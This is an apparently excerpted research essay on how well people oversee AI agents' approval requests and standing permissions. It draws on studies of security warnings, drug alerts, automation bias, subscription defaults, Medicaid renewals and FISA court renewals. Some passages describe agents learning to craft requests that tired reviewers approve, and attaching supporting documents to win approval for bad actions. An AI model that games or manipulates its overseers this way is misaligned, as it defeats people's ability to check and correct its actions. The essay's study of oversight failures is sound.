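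Firefox's SSL warning took three clicks to dismiss and Chrome's took one. Akhawe and Felt doubt that the extra clicks mattered much. In Firefox, 84% of the people who made the first two clicks also made the third, and Chrome's malware warning had a higher click-through rate than Firefox's despite needing an extra click. People seem to decide once and then click as often as they have to. But Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025) found in *Designing Consent* that putting cookie banner options behind extra clicks strongly affected what people chose. Perhaps few people care enough about cookies to look for a hidden option, while somebody who wants to reach a site will persist. If so, an extra click would rarely stop users from approving a command that is holding up their work, but moving "Always allow" to a second screen might make them choose it less often.

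Google later gave Chrome's SSL warning visual cues that encouraged people to leave the site, and the share who left rose from 37% to 62%. A browser can encourage one choice because leaving a suspect site is usually safer. Software that requests approval for an agent's action often can't determine which answer is right.

Technical skill didn't reliably make people more careful. Linux users, who tend to be more technical, dismissed 34.8% of Firefox's phishing warnings, compared with 8.9% for Windows users, although Linux offers no extra protection against phishing. Users of coding agents are also mostly technical, so they may be no more careful when approving an agent's actions.

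People may heed warnings more often in real life than in laboratory studies. Laboratory studies of a similar, older Firefox warning had found click-through rates of 55% to 80%, far above the 33% in the field. In one of these studies, 46% of participants said they had clicked through because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task. The same reasons may have lowered the catch rate of Anthropic's testers.

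### Repeated and familiar warnings

Akhawe and Felt also found signs of fatigue. The most common SSL error in Chrome accounted for 56% of the warnings, and people dismissed its warning 81.8% of the time. They dismissed a rarer warning, for expired certificates, 57.4% of the time and took longer to do it. But the common error tends to recur on the same sites, where people may have learned that it is harmless.

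People can also apply a habit learned from familiar dialogs to one they have never seen before. Böhme and Köpsell (2010), in *Trained to accept*, showed each of 80,000 users of an online privacy tool one of twelve versions of a consent request. The more the request looked like a software license agreement, the more readily people accepted it. Polite wording and buttons that presented the decision as voluntary made them less likely to consent. An agent's requests to list a folder and to erase a disk often appear in the same box with the same buttons, which encourages people to treat them alike.

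Changing how a warning looks seems to slow habituation. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) scanned people's brains over a working week and found that attention to repeated warnings declined but partly recovered between days. It declined less when the warnings' appearance kept changing. In a second, three-week experiment, people saw permission warnings as they installed phone apps. Those who saw varied warnings continued to heed them more than those who saw standard ones.

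Changing a prompt's appearance may get someone to look at it, but it won't help them work out what `cargo build` will run. Habituation in this narrow sense is probably a minor problem for a weekly job, since attention partly recovers overnight. A manager who ignores the fortieth Friday message is more likely relying on the previous 39 good runs, and a new color scheme won't change that reliance.

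### Drug-safety alerts

When a doctor orders a drug, prescribing software checks the order against the patient's record and interrupts with an alert if it finds a problem such as an allergy. The doctor can then change the order or override the alert. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies of drug interaction alerts. Clinicians overrode 79.8% of these alerts on average, and the rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%.

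Many overrides are reasonable, for example when the patient has already taken the two drugs together without trouble. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) compared 23 studies, most of which had pharmacists or doctors judge the overrides afterwards.

| Subject of the alert | Alerts overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
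|---|---|---|
| Allergy | 46–95% | 63–100% |
| Drug interaction | 56–96% | 0–95% |
| Dose | 82–97% | 44–89% |
| Kidney function | 74–97% | 27–88% |
| Older patients | 2–87% | 14–57% |

The range for drug interactions is so wide partly because each study set its own standard for an appropriate override. In two studies of American outpatient care, both covering 2009 to 2011, reviewers judged 12% and 68% of the interaction overrides appropriate, although the reviewers within each study agreed closely with one another. Likewise, when a company audits its agent approvals, the number it counts as bad will depend heavily on who sets the standard.

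Alerts that change what doctors do may not help patients. Holbrook, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, found only eight controlled studies, with 43,413 patients in total. The alerts roughly doubled the odds of a change in prescribing. The odds of a harmful interaction fell by 14%, but the 95% interval runs from a 44% fall to a 34% rise, so the alerts may have prevented a good deal of harm or none.

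The 80% override rate is a poor predictor of how users will respond to an agent's approval requests because the roles are reversed. The doctor wrote the order and usually has more information about the patient than the software does. An agent writes its own commands, and the person approving them may know very little about how it arrived at them. Doctors therefore often have better grounds for overriding an alert than users have for approving an agent's command.

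### What happens when hospitals cut alerts

*Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* (2025), a review, describes a large hospital whose software produced an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92% of them clinically insignificant. The hospital replaced it with a more selective version, which cut alerts by 75% and improved acceptance. Even if the new version kept every clinically significant alert, those would make up only about 4 of the remaining 12 per admission.

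Removing alerts that deserve to be overridden can raise the acceptance rate even if doctors read the remaining alerts no more carefully. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs*, the study that judged 68% of overrides appropriate, covered primary care practices that had already screened out many unimportant alerts. Doctors there accepted 40% of alerts, about twice the average in O'Sullivan and colleagues' review. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026) notes that studies have shown proposed remedies for alert fatigue, such as ranking alerts by severity, to be feasible only at single sites.

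Some evidence suggests that doctors are less likely to accept alerts when there are more of them. *Pharmacists' Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review* cites a study in which acceptance fell by about 30% with each additional alert during a patient's visit. At that rate, a doctor would be about a sixth as likely to accept the sixth alert as the first. But patients who set off six alerts are often on complicated treatments that their doctors have already thought through, so alert fatigue may explain only part of the drop.

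The closest medical parallel to a renewal notice comes from *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025). The software warned doctors that a patient's genes might make certain painkillers unsuitable, and repeated the warning at refills. Doctors were more likely to override each additional alert, especially if the patient had used the drug before. They were more likely to accept an alert after a long gap between prescriptions, with the clearest change at 409 days, and the paper suggests silencing repeats for about a year. The gap may have restored the doctors' attention, or the patient's circumstances may have changed. The second explanation would favor asking people to renew a standing permission when circumstances change, however much time has passed.

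### When bad requests are rare

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for tools in cluttered images, a simplified version of screening luggage. Participants missed about 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and about 30% when only one image in 100 did.

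This probably happens partly because people stop searching sooner when they expect to find nothing, and partly because they need stronger evidence before they say they have found something. They can come to need stronger evidence without paying any less attention. Suppose a reviewer distinguishes bad requests from good ones as well as the volunteers who used the best prompt in Hossain and colleagues' experiment (a d′ of 1.77). If half the requests are bad, signal detection theory implies that the reviewer makes the fewest mistakes by catching 81% of them and wrongly stopping 19% of the good ones. If one in 100 is bad, the reviewer makes the fewest mistakes by catching only about 4% of the bad ones, because most requests that look suspicious are then harmless.

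Wolfe and colleagues' participants didn't go nearly that far, and reading a short prompt differs from searching an image. Still, the calculation helps explain why experiments in which half the requests are bad may greatly overstate how well reviewers would perform at work.

It also suggests two ways to help reviewers catch more bad actions. If missing a bad action is 99 times as harmful as stopping a good one, the best catch rate returns to 81% when one in 100 actions is bad. A prompt that shows the possible loss clearly might therefore improve reviewing even if the reviewer gets no better at recognizing danger, though it would also lead to more false stops. The other way is to plant harmful requests so that bad ones are less rare. To raise their share from one in 1,000 to one in 50, a company would have to add about 20 planted requests to every 1,000 real ones.

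### Following wrong advice

A warning gives people a reason to stop, whereas an agent's request asks them to go ahead. Research on machine advice is a closer match in this respect. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (2026) explains the two kinds of mistake this research distinguishes. A commission error is following wrong advice despite evidence against it, as approving the March deletion would be. An omission error is failing to act because the machine gave no prompt, such as missing a bad action because the agent never asked about it.

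Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed studies from aviation, medicine and the military in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*. They attributed both over-reliance on automation and failure to check its advice to how people divide their attention. According to the summary in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), people are especially likely to skip their own checks when they have a lot else to deal with. This fits coding agents well, since the person approving commands usually has other work to finish.

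*Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with advice they believed came from an AI system. The advice was right on the first 10, to build trust, and wrong on 12 of the next 40. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the advice was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers' accuracy fell less, from 82.3% to 45.5%.

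In another experiment that Sánchez describes, physicians did about equally badly with the same wrong advice whether they thought it came from an AI system or a human expert, so the machine may not be the main problem. A second human approver who knows the first one approved might also be less independent than a company hopes.

People find it harder to reject advice when evidence seems to support it. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer questions about skin conditions, then see an AI system's answer with its sources and decide whether to change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But in 48 cases the physician was right at first and the system was wrong. Physicians kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 such cases when they thought none of the sources supported the system's answer,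 and in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. The numbers are small, and wrong answers that seemed well supported may have been harder to recognize as wrong anyway. Still, an agent that attaches a log or a policy document to its request could win approval for a bad action in the same way.

Some studies report much less harm. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists became less accurate after seeing AI advice in only 0.6% of 5,264 readings, but the system was wrong in only 120 of them. The paper classified 12 of those errors, or about one in ten, as adopted and harmful. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) similarly found that wrong advice overturned a correct judgment in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, but the 560 include cases in which the advice was right.

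Like the physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study, the pathologists in that second study gave their own estimate before seeing the advice. Someone approving an agent's action normally sees the proposal first and has no earlier judgment to compare it with. A company could imitate the experiments by asking the manager, before showing the agent's figure, how many records the Friday job should delete. A manager who typed "about 400" would easily notice if the agent's figure was 9,200.

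### Does supervising agents make people worse at it?

The discussion so far has treated the reviewer's ability as fixed, even if attention varied. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that working with agents wears down this ability, or in their words, "oversight degrades the overseer". Users have to do their own job while following plans, tool calls and explanations that arrive faster than they can read them, so they start to rely on shortcuts, such as trusting a fluent summary. The agent also does the work that would have kept their skills fresh, so they are least able to step in when something unusual happens. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this last problem in 1983 as an irony of automation.

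Mitchell and colleagues also describe the risk of a feedback loop. If developers treat approvals as a sign of good work and train agents on them, agents may learn to produce requests that tired people approve, even if nobody intends that. They don't show that this has happened in a deployed agent.

The most direct evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced doctors in Poland before and after their clinics introduced software that highlights possible growths. In procedures done without the software, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterward. The study compared two three-month periods without a control group, so changes in the patients or the season could explain some of the drop. It also doesn't show how long the effect lasts.

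The strongest contrary evidence comes from larger, randomized trials of people working with AI. In a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, breast screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and reduced the reading workload by 44%. Cancers that appeared between screenings were no more common with AI support. In another trial, doctors found at least one growth in 54.8% of colonoscopy patients when they used software, compared with 40.4% without it. People can evidently work well with a machine for long periods, at least when it marks a spot on an image that they can check quickly.

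An agent's action is often harder to check than that. Sánchez suggests that AI helps most when its output is easy to check, and contrasts the screening trials with one in which 50 physicians diagnosed complex written cases. Physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76%, those without it 74%, and GPT-4 alone 92%. The physicians may have gained so little from GPT-4 because they couldn't tell when to believe it.

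The evidence for Mitchell and colleagues' slogan is also mostly about using AI rather than supervising it. A company might avoid some of the harm by having the reviewer keep doing part of the work by hand. For the Friday job, a manager who personally clears one month's records each year would remember what a normal list looks like. Mitchell and colleagues recommend such practice, along with rotating reviewers, planting known errors, and separating the reviewer from anyone who benefits from approval. Rotation and planted errors have the advantage of not relying on reviewers to notice when they are tired. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is also a form of workplace surveillance.

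### Article 14 and its critics

The European Union's AI Act turns some of this research into law. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. It also names automation bias and requires providers to enable overseers "to remain aware" that they may rely too much on the system's output. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) say they believe this is the first time EU law has named the bias.

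These oversight duties do not apply yet. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that an amendment adopted in 2026 moved the date to December 2, 2027 for standalone high-risk systems, such as certain systems used in education or asylum decisions. The duties will apply to other high-risk systems in August 2028. The amendment did not change the duties, and Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that it mainly gave the EU more time. An agent that deletes old customer records would probably fall outside the high-risk category.

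Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the awareness duty falls on the provider, while the organization using the system controls many causes of automation bias, such as workload and incentives. That organization must assign competent people to oversight, but the awareness rule doesn't cover it. The rule would also be hard to enforce, because proving that an overseer was biased requires knowing what an unbiased one would have decided. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the technical standards for applying the Act should refer to current research on automation bias.

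Awareness may not be enough to prevent automation bias. Sánchez describes a randomized trial of 44 physicians who had all completed 20 hours of training in AI. Those who received suggestions with planted errors still reasoned less accurately than those who received sound ones. The training didn't prevent this effect. It may have reduced it, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), technology policy researcher Ben Green reviewed 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask of them. Green argues that requiring oversight can therefore do harm, because it makes a flawed system look safe enough to adopt and shifts the blame for its mistakes to the person supervising it. Green would instead require a government agency to justify using the algorithm at all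 and show evidence that the proposed oversight works, before the public reviews the decision. By that standard, a company couldn't cite an approval gate as a safeguard until it had measured how many bad requests its own reviewers stop.

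## Field experiments on renewal and default rules

Research on warnings mostly concerns decisions people make when software prompts them. A standing permission can run for months without anyone making a decision, so whether it continues depends largely on the default. Economists have studied defaults in newspaper subscriptions, retirement plans and public health insurance. These studies don't involve AI agents, but they measure how long people keep things they no longer want and how often people lose things they do want.

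### A newspaper trial that renews itself

Miller, Sahni and Strulov-Shlain (2026), in *Sophisticated Consumers with Inertia*, ran an experiment with a large European newspaper. Between May and August 2018, readers who reached the paywall saw a randomly chosen trial offer. Trials lasted two or four weeks and were free or cost €0.99. Some became a paid subscription unless the reader cancelled (an auto-renew default), and others ended unless the reader renewed (a lapse default). Prices after the trial were the same for everyone. The researchers dropped one of the eight groups because of a technical error, which left about 1.4 million readers, and tracked subscriptions until April 2020.

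Many readers cared whether a trial renewed automatically, although anyone sure of cancelling on time had little reason to. About 344 of every 100,000 readers who saw a trial that ended automatically took out some kind of subscription during the trial period. Among those who saw a trial that renewed automatically, the figure was about 225 per 100,000, or 35% lower. The researchers roughly estimated that automatic renewal put people off as much as adding €4 to the price of the trial.

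Readers who accepted an auto-renewing trial tended to stay subscribed. For several months afterwards, the auto-renew group spent more days subscribed than the auto-cancel group, by 20% to 38% in most of those months. The difference disappeared after about a year and then reversed. Over the whole period, 23% fewer readers ever subscribed in the auto-renew group than in the auto-cancel group.

Many of the people who stayed subscribed under auto-renewal weren't reading the newspaper. Among those who took the two-week €0.99 trial, 85 people in the auto-renew group were still subscribed in the two weeks after it ended, and 49% of them visited the site in that time. In the auto-cancel group, 75 were subscribed in those two weeks, and 91% of them visited.

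Miller and colleagues estimate that someone who wants to cancel has an 85% chance of failing to do so in any given month (95% interval 74% to 90%). An unwanted subscription would then last between six and seven months on average, by the renewal formula given earlier. They also estimate that a little under half of readers are prone to this inertia, and that roughly 83% to 92% of those readers know they are. These shares are less certain than the take-up figures because they rely on a model that sorts all readers into three types.

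Some readers may also have stayed away out of annoyance. Late in the study, the auto-renew group had fewer subscribers than the auto-cancel group. Both groups had faced identical terms since the trial ended, so foresight about the trial can't easily explain the difference.

The lapse default drew about 53% more subscribers during the trial period, which suggests that an end date on an agent permission may affect how many people grant it as well as how long it lasts. If 53% more people clicked a 30-day "Always allow" button than a permanent one, the average permission would have to be more than a third shorter to reduce the total time that permissions are in force. The effect is probably smaller for agents, because the newspaper's readers could expect to be charged if they forgot to cancel. About half of Claude Code's users had written allow-rules for shell commands, so the lack of an end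 date evidently doesn't deter many of them.

The experiment also shows that studying only the people who accepted an offer can mislead. Auto-renewal raised conversion to at least a month of paid subscription by 1,200% among readers who took a trial, but it reduced the number who ever subscribed among all readers who saw an offer. Records of saved permissions can mislead in the same way because they leave out everyone who declined to save one.

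### Card replacement as a forced choice

Einav and colleagues used the replacement of expired or lost bank cards instead of an experiment. A replacement card usually has new details, so a subscription charged to the old card stops unless the subscriber enters them. For a short time, the default changes from renewal to lapse, for reasons unrelated to the service.

The researchers used records from a large American card network to study ten subscription services. They selected accounts whose card had been replaced exactly once, at 6, 12 or 18 months after the person signed up. To avoid mistaking an abandoned card for a cancelled subscription, they kept only accounts with at least one payment of any kind in each of 25 months. This left about 635,000 subscriptions. For each month after sign-up, they calculated the share of original subscribers who were still paying, then compared the drop in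 that share around card replacement with the drop at other times.

In a normal month, about 2 of every 100 original subscribers left. In each of the two months around a card replacement, whose exact date the data don't show, about 8 did. The number of grocery purchases on the account returned to its previous level after the replacement, which suggests that most people kept using it rather than moving their spending to another card.

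To use this spike to estimate revenue, Einav and colleagues assumed that the value of a service to each subscriber drifts over time, and that an attentive subscriber cancels as soon as the service is worth less than its price. They also assumed that each subscriber has a fixed chance of being attentive in a normal month, and that everyone is attentive in the month of a replacement. For each service, they chose the model parameters that best reproduced the observed cancellations, then simulated ten years of subscriptions with and without inattention.

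| Service | Average months subscribed if always attentive | Average months at estimated attention | Extra revenue from inattention |
|---|---|---|---|
| G | 20.4 | 23.8 | 14% |
| B | 3.9 | 14.2 | 230% |
| I | 3.9 | 54.7 | 116% |
| Average of all ten | 13.2 | 34.0 | 87% |

(The months leave out people who would never cancel even if they were always attentive. Service I has many of them, which is why its extra revenue is lower than service B's.)

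A service with the average increase would earn about 47% of its revenue from months that attentive subscribers would not have paid for. That figure depends on the assumption that everybody makes a considered choice when a card is replaced. It could be too high, because somebody who wanted to keep a subscription but didn't get around to entering the new details counts as having chosen to cancel. Of the accounts that stopped paying for two months or more, about 20% later came back, so at least some cancellations weren't final. The figure could also be too low, because some companies receive new card details automatically and their subscribers never faced a choice. Allowing for this made the estimated revenue from inattention larger.

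People may also know about an unwanted subscription but find it too much trouble to cancel. When Einav and colleagues modeled this explanation instead of inattention, the extra revenue averaged 120%. Their data can't separate the two explanations, although they think inattention probably matters more. In *Discussion*, a commentary on the study, Strulov-Shlain argues that the right remedy depends on why people don't cancel. A reminder would help an agent's owner who has forgotten a permission, while an owner who can't find the setting needs an easier way to revoke it.

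In both models, requiring an active choice every six months removes a little under half of the extra revenue. Forced choices could achieve more where people are less attentive. The unwanted permission in the earlier example lasted 33 months on average, and a decision every six months would limit it to six months. This assumes people decide carefully, and a renewal notice may encourage less care than replacing a card does, because clicking "Continue" is quicker than entering a card number.

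### Savings defaults that faded

The best-known evidence on defaults comes from 401(k) plans, the retirement accounts that many American employers offer. Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea reported in 2001 that far more employees contributed when the employer enrolled them automatically and let them opt out. Many employers and several countries have since adopted automatic enrollment. Some plans also use auto-escalation, which raises each person's contribution every year unless they object.

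The long-run effect on savings is much smaller than the early results suggested. Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller than We Thought*, studied nine companies that introduced automatic enrollment, auto-escalation or both. They compared 62,430 employees hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before. The companies didn't assign people at random, but the two groups joined close together in time. Methods like those of the early studies put the average increase in savings at 2.6% of income, while a fuller count puts it at 0.6%.

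Part of the difference comes from people who were never enrolled automatically. Many joined later or raised their contributions on their own, which narrowed the gap between the groups. Employees also changed jobs often. Some left before earning the right to keep their employer's contributions, and on average people withdrew 42% of their balances in cash when they left.

The early studies also overestimated how many people would accept auto-escalation. An influential estimate put acceptance at about 85%, but it mostly counted people who hadn't opted out before the first increase was due. Choi and colleagues measured acceptance on the day each increase was due. Across 21 plans, 43% of employees accepted the first increase, 36% the second and 29% the third. Acceptance was higher, at 60% to 63%, in plans run by the investment company Vanguard. Choi and colleagues suggest this may be because the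 date of the increase was more noticeable to employees in their own sample.

People seem to tolerate a default more easily before it causes them a visible loss. A higher contribution shrinks an employee's paycheck, which gives the employee a reason to check the setting. A permission to delete records causes no such regular loss, so an agent's auto-renew default may well last longer than a savings default. The study is also a reason to keep tracking any new renewal rule after its first deadline, because an earlier count would have missed most of the people who opted out.

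### When renewal takes away something people need

Medicaid, the American public health insurance program for people with low incomes, shows the harm a lapse default can do. States normally check once a year whether each person still qualifies. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Congress gave states extra money if they kept nearly everyone enrolled. Enrollment in Medicaid and a related program for children grew from 71 million in February 2020 to 94 million in March 2023, after which states had to start checking again.

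A state first had to check information it already held, such as income records from a food assistance program. If that information confirmed that a person qualified, the state renewed their coverage without contacting them. Otherwise, it asked the person for more information and ended their coverage if they didn't answer in time.

According to *Medicaid and Children's Health Insurance*, a 2025 report from GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, states completed 89.0 million eligibility checks between March 2023 and September 2024 and ended coverage in 26.8 million cases. In about 70% of those cases, or nearly 19 million, the state ended coverage for procedural reasons, such as an unreturned form, without establishing that the person no longer qualified.

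It's unclear how many of these people still qualified. Someone with a new job and better insurance might reasonably have ignored the letter, and at least 3.5 million of those who lost coverage got a plan through the public insurance marketplaces. But the government had estimated that 40% of white non-Latino people and 52% of Latino people who lost coverage would still be eligible. Of those dropped from full coverage between April and December 2023, about 14% were back by March 2024.

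That low rate of return doesn't show that the others no longer needed the insurance. Public Health Post's *Medicaid Renewal and the Risks of Unenrollment* reports that more than half of people who miss a renewal deadline are still without Medicaid at least 12 months later. A newspaper reader whose trial has ended sees the paywall at the next visit and can renew with a click, but someone who has lost health insurance may not find out until they need treatment, and then has to apply again. A lapsed agent permission could resemble the first case, like the daily report mentioned earlier, or the second, like the nightly backup.

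More frequent checks increase the risk that eligible people lose coverage because they miss a deadline. A new federal law requires states to check the eligibility of low-income adults who qualify through Medicaid's expansion at least every six months (Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, 2026). Previously, states could check no more than once a year. If 10% of eligible people miss each deadline, two checks a year would remove 19% of them instead of 10%.

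### Reminders, effort and automatic checks

Myerson (2025) reports a large field experiment that tested whether better reminders could prevent these losses. Everyone close to a Medicaid deadline received a postcard or text message about the help available, and some also received a phone call. The call raised renewals by 1 percentage point, or 1.5%, and reduced procedural denials by 1.1 points. It helped some groups more, including children (2 points) and tribal members (4 points). Changing the written message made no difference. *Navigating Medicaid*, the summary of the same experiment, notes that more than 20% of the addresses or phone numbers may have been wrong, so some people may not have received the message, whatever its wording.

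Removing the paperwork had a larger effect. A study led by Pamela Herd and Don Moynihan examined four states that received federal help to renew more people's Medicaid coverage from existing data. According to the Ford School of Public Policy's *Automatic Medicaid renewals increase coverage, reduce procedural denials, and administrative burden* (2025), automatic renewals rose by 21.6 percentage points and overall renewals by 7.7 points, while procedural denials fell by more than 8 points. If the first two figures are shares of the same cases, nearly two-thirds of the additional automatic renewals went to people who would otherwise have renewed by filling in forms.

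The states' own records are consistent with this. Of the six states that ended coverage least often, five made more than 65% of their renewals automatically. However, GAO notes that states also differed in their rules and in other temporary measures. Maine had the lowest rate of ending coverage, 8%, partly because it stopped procedural removals for about a year.

Software could apply the same procedure to agents by checking whether the conditions of a permission still hold and asking the owner only when the checks are inconclusive. For the Friday job, it could check that the manager still works at the company, that the database hasn't changed and that recent runs stayed close to 400 records. These checks can spare the manager some questions, but a job that passes all of them may still be pointless. Medicaid has written rules for who qualifies, whereas no database records whether a manager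 still wants old customers deleted every week.

One answer can also take less effort than the other. At the newspaper, renewing a trial set to expire took one click on a link emailed about five days before the end, while cancelling a subscription took a call, a letter, an email or a message through the website. Agent products have a milder version of this imbalance, since "Always allow" appears in the prompt but the control for revoking it is on a separate page. A renewal notice with "Continue" and "End" side by side would make both answers equally easy.

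New information seems to do surprisingly little to get people to end things they don't want. Cancellations rose fourfold when subscribers' cards were replaced, even though the replacement gave them no new information about the service. Some of the ten services raised prices by a dollar or two during the study, with a negligible effect on cancellations. The price rises gave people a reason to reconsider, but subscriptions still continued if they did nothing. Changing what happens when people do nothing may therefore accomplish more than adding facts to a notice they can ignore. Facts in the prompt did make a large difference in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, where the task was to recognize a dangerous permission.

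It also matters who is harmed when something lapses by mistake. A newspaper loses money when a satisfied reader forgets to renew, so it sends several emails and makes renewal easy. When Medicaid coverage lapses by mistake, most of the harm falls on the patient, who may not know about the deadline and can't fix the state's records. The state loses some money too, because re-enrolling a person costs more than renewing their coverage. A company could run into the same problem if its security team sets an expiry date for every agent permission but the payroll department has to deal with the failed run. The people who depend on a job should at least get the expiry notice, along with whoever first approved the job.

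### Where the comparison with agents breaks down

Subscribers get bills, so even those who ignore most of their statements have a regular chance to notice a subscription. An unused permission may produce no bill, message or other sign that it exists. The monthly chance of noticing a subscription, roughly 15% to 18%, is therefore probably too high an estimate for agent permissions, perhaps by a lot.

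The harm from an unwanted permission is also less predictable than the small, known monthly cost of an unwanted subscription. The permission may do no harm for years and then let an agent delete a database, and the loss may fall on customers who never agreed to grant it.

These studies also measure whether people give up things they don't want, but people can want a permission that is dangerous. In March, the manager still wanted the Friday clean-up and would have renewed it. A lapse default would have ended the job only if the manager had missed the notice, and missing it would have been unrelated to the faulty search.

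One proposal is to ask for renewed approval only when something has gone unused. Einav and colleagues suggest that companies selling digital subscriptions could be required to get a new decision from the customer once an account has been dormant for some time. This would have reached many of the newspaper's silent subscribers without bothering its regular readers. Google's Android phone software has had a similar rule for apps since version 11, released in 2020. It can withdraw an app's access to things such as the camera and location if the user hasn't opened the app for a few months, and the app then has to request access again. A mistaken withdrawal usually does little harm, because the user is holding the phone when the request appears.

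The rule would suit an agent permission saved for a single project and then forgotten. It works less well for scheduled tasks, because a weekly job uses its permission every week whether or not anyone still wants the results. Software would need to measure the owner's activity instead of the agent's. It could, for example, ask for a new decision when nobody has opened the last eight reports. Jobs such as backups and clean-ups give people nothing to read, so they probably need a fixed review date.

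There is very little direct evidence on renewing agent permissions. None of the controlled experiments on agents described earlier varied whether a permission expired or how often its owner had to renew it. Participants in Yan's study wrote standing rules but used them for only one short session. Any estimate of how long an unwanted agent permission would last, or how often a wanted one would lapse, is therefore extrapolated from subscriptions and benefits.

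A company that makes agents could run the missing experiment fairly easily. When users click "Always allow", it could randomly assign them a permission that has no end date, one that lapses after 30 days, or one that lapses after a period of inactivity by the owner. The company would need to show users the terms before they choose and count those who decline, since the newspaper's results looked completely different when decliners were left out. It should follow the permissions through several deadlines and ask a sample of owners which ones they still want. To learn whether people examine what they renew, it could also add harmless test permissions that are plainly too broad and count how many are renewed.

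## Records of institutions that must periodically renew a power

Until somebody runs that experiment, the closest evidence is records of people re-approving a continuing power in government and corporate security. A US court renewed a surveillance program about every 90 days for nine years, and managers at large companies regularly confirm which employees should keep access to which systems.

Neither record has a comparison group. If a renewal changes nothing, the power may have deserved to continue, the reviewer may not have examined it, or the prospect of review may have deterred its holder from misusing it. The records can still show what reviewers knew at each decision and what they did when they learned more.

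### Ten renewals on a false description

In May 2006, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which considers government surveillance requests in secret, first let the National Security Agency (NSA) collect nearly all call records from certain American phone companies. The records listed who called whom, when and for how long, but not what anyone said. Each order ended after about 90 days unless the court renewed it. By January 2014 the court had authorized the program 36 times, according to an official quoted in PBS NewsHour's *FISA court reauthorizes NSA phone surveillance program* (2014).

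The power lapsed unless it was renewed, which was a much stricter default than any agent product offers. The NSA could search the records only for phone numbers that it had reasonable grounds to link to certain terrorist groups, and every renewal application had to report how the agency had applied the rules.

The first of those reports, in August 2006, described an "alert list" of phone numbers that the NSA compared with new call records every day. The report indicated that all the foreign numbers on the list had passed the test. Most numbers on the list had not. By January 2009, only 1,935 of 17,835 (11%) had passed, according to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Order* (2009). The government repeated the false description in every report through December 2008. The court renewed the program every 90 days, so it relied on that description for about ten approvals.

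At a hearing in August 2006, one of the judges asked the NSA's witness to affirm that the report was accurate. The NSA lawyer who drafted it had asked colleagues to check that everything in it was true. The agency later explained that the people involved had understood the report's terms differently, and that nobody had a complete technical understanding of the system.

Justice Department officials learned of the error between renewals, around the time of an NSA briefing in January 2009, and reported it to the court. Other breaches had emerged. In one five-day period, 31 analysts had searched the records using 2,373 foreign numbers without realizing which database they were in.

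In March 2009, Judge Reggie Walton concluded that the NSA had broken the safeguards so often that they had "never functioned effectively". He still let the NSA keep collecting the records under the program, which the government had called vital to national security. But the NSA needed the court's permission for each number it wanted to search, except when a life was in imminent danger.

The next renewal, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Primary Order* (2009), granted the government's application "in part" and kept these limits. To regain normal access, the government had to complete a technical review, swear that it had tested its fixes, and explain the program's value. A similar order for the Friday clean-up would let the agent keep compiling its weekly list but require approval for each deletion until somebody repaired the search.

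During the review, the NSA found a second automated tool that searched the records without the required approval. The government also found that other agencies had access to search results they should not have seen. The court restored normal access in September 2009, under more detailed rules. That month the NSA reported several more cases of mishandling, according to a case summary by Homan and Kincaid (2014). The new rules evidently didn't end the breaches, although most of the later ones were isolated.

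### Routine renewals and an expiry date

The public learned about the program in June 2013, when Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked documents about it. That August, seven years after the first order, a judge issued the court's first opinion explaining why the program was lawful.

Defenders cited the court's long involvement as evidence that the program was legal. Kaufman (2014), a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, disputed this. The renewals were not 36 independent judgments, because the judges relied for years on the same inaccurate description from the same agency. The original application also relied heavily on a 2004 opinion about internet records, as the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board notes.

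In January 2014 the board, a federal watchdog, recommended ending the program. It had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the phone records made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. The Department of Justice said that from February, at the president's direction, the NSA again needed a judge's approval before each search, except in emergencies. But the renewals continued. Later that year the Office of the Director of National Intelligence explained that the government had requested another 90 days because Congress had not yet passed a replacement. The digital rights group EFF pointed out that the recommendation's status was still "Not implemented" a year after the board made it.

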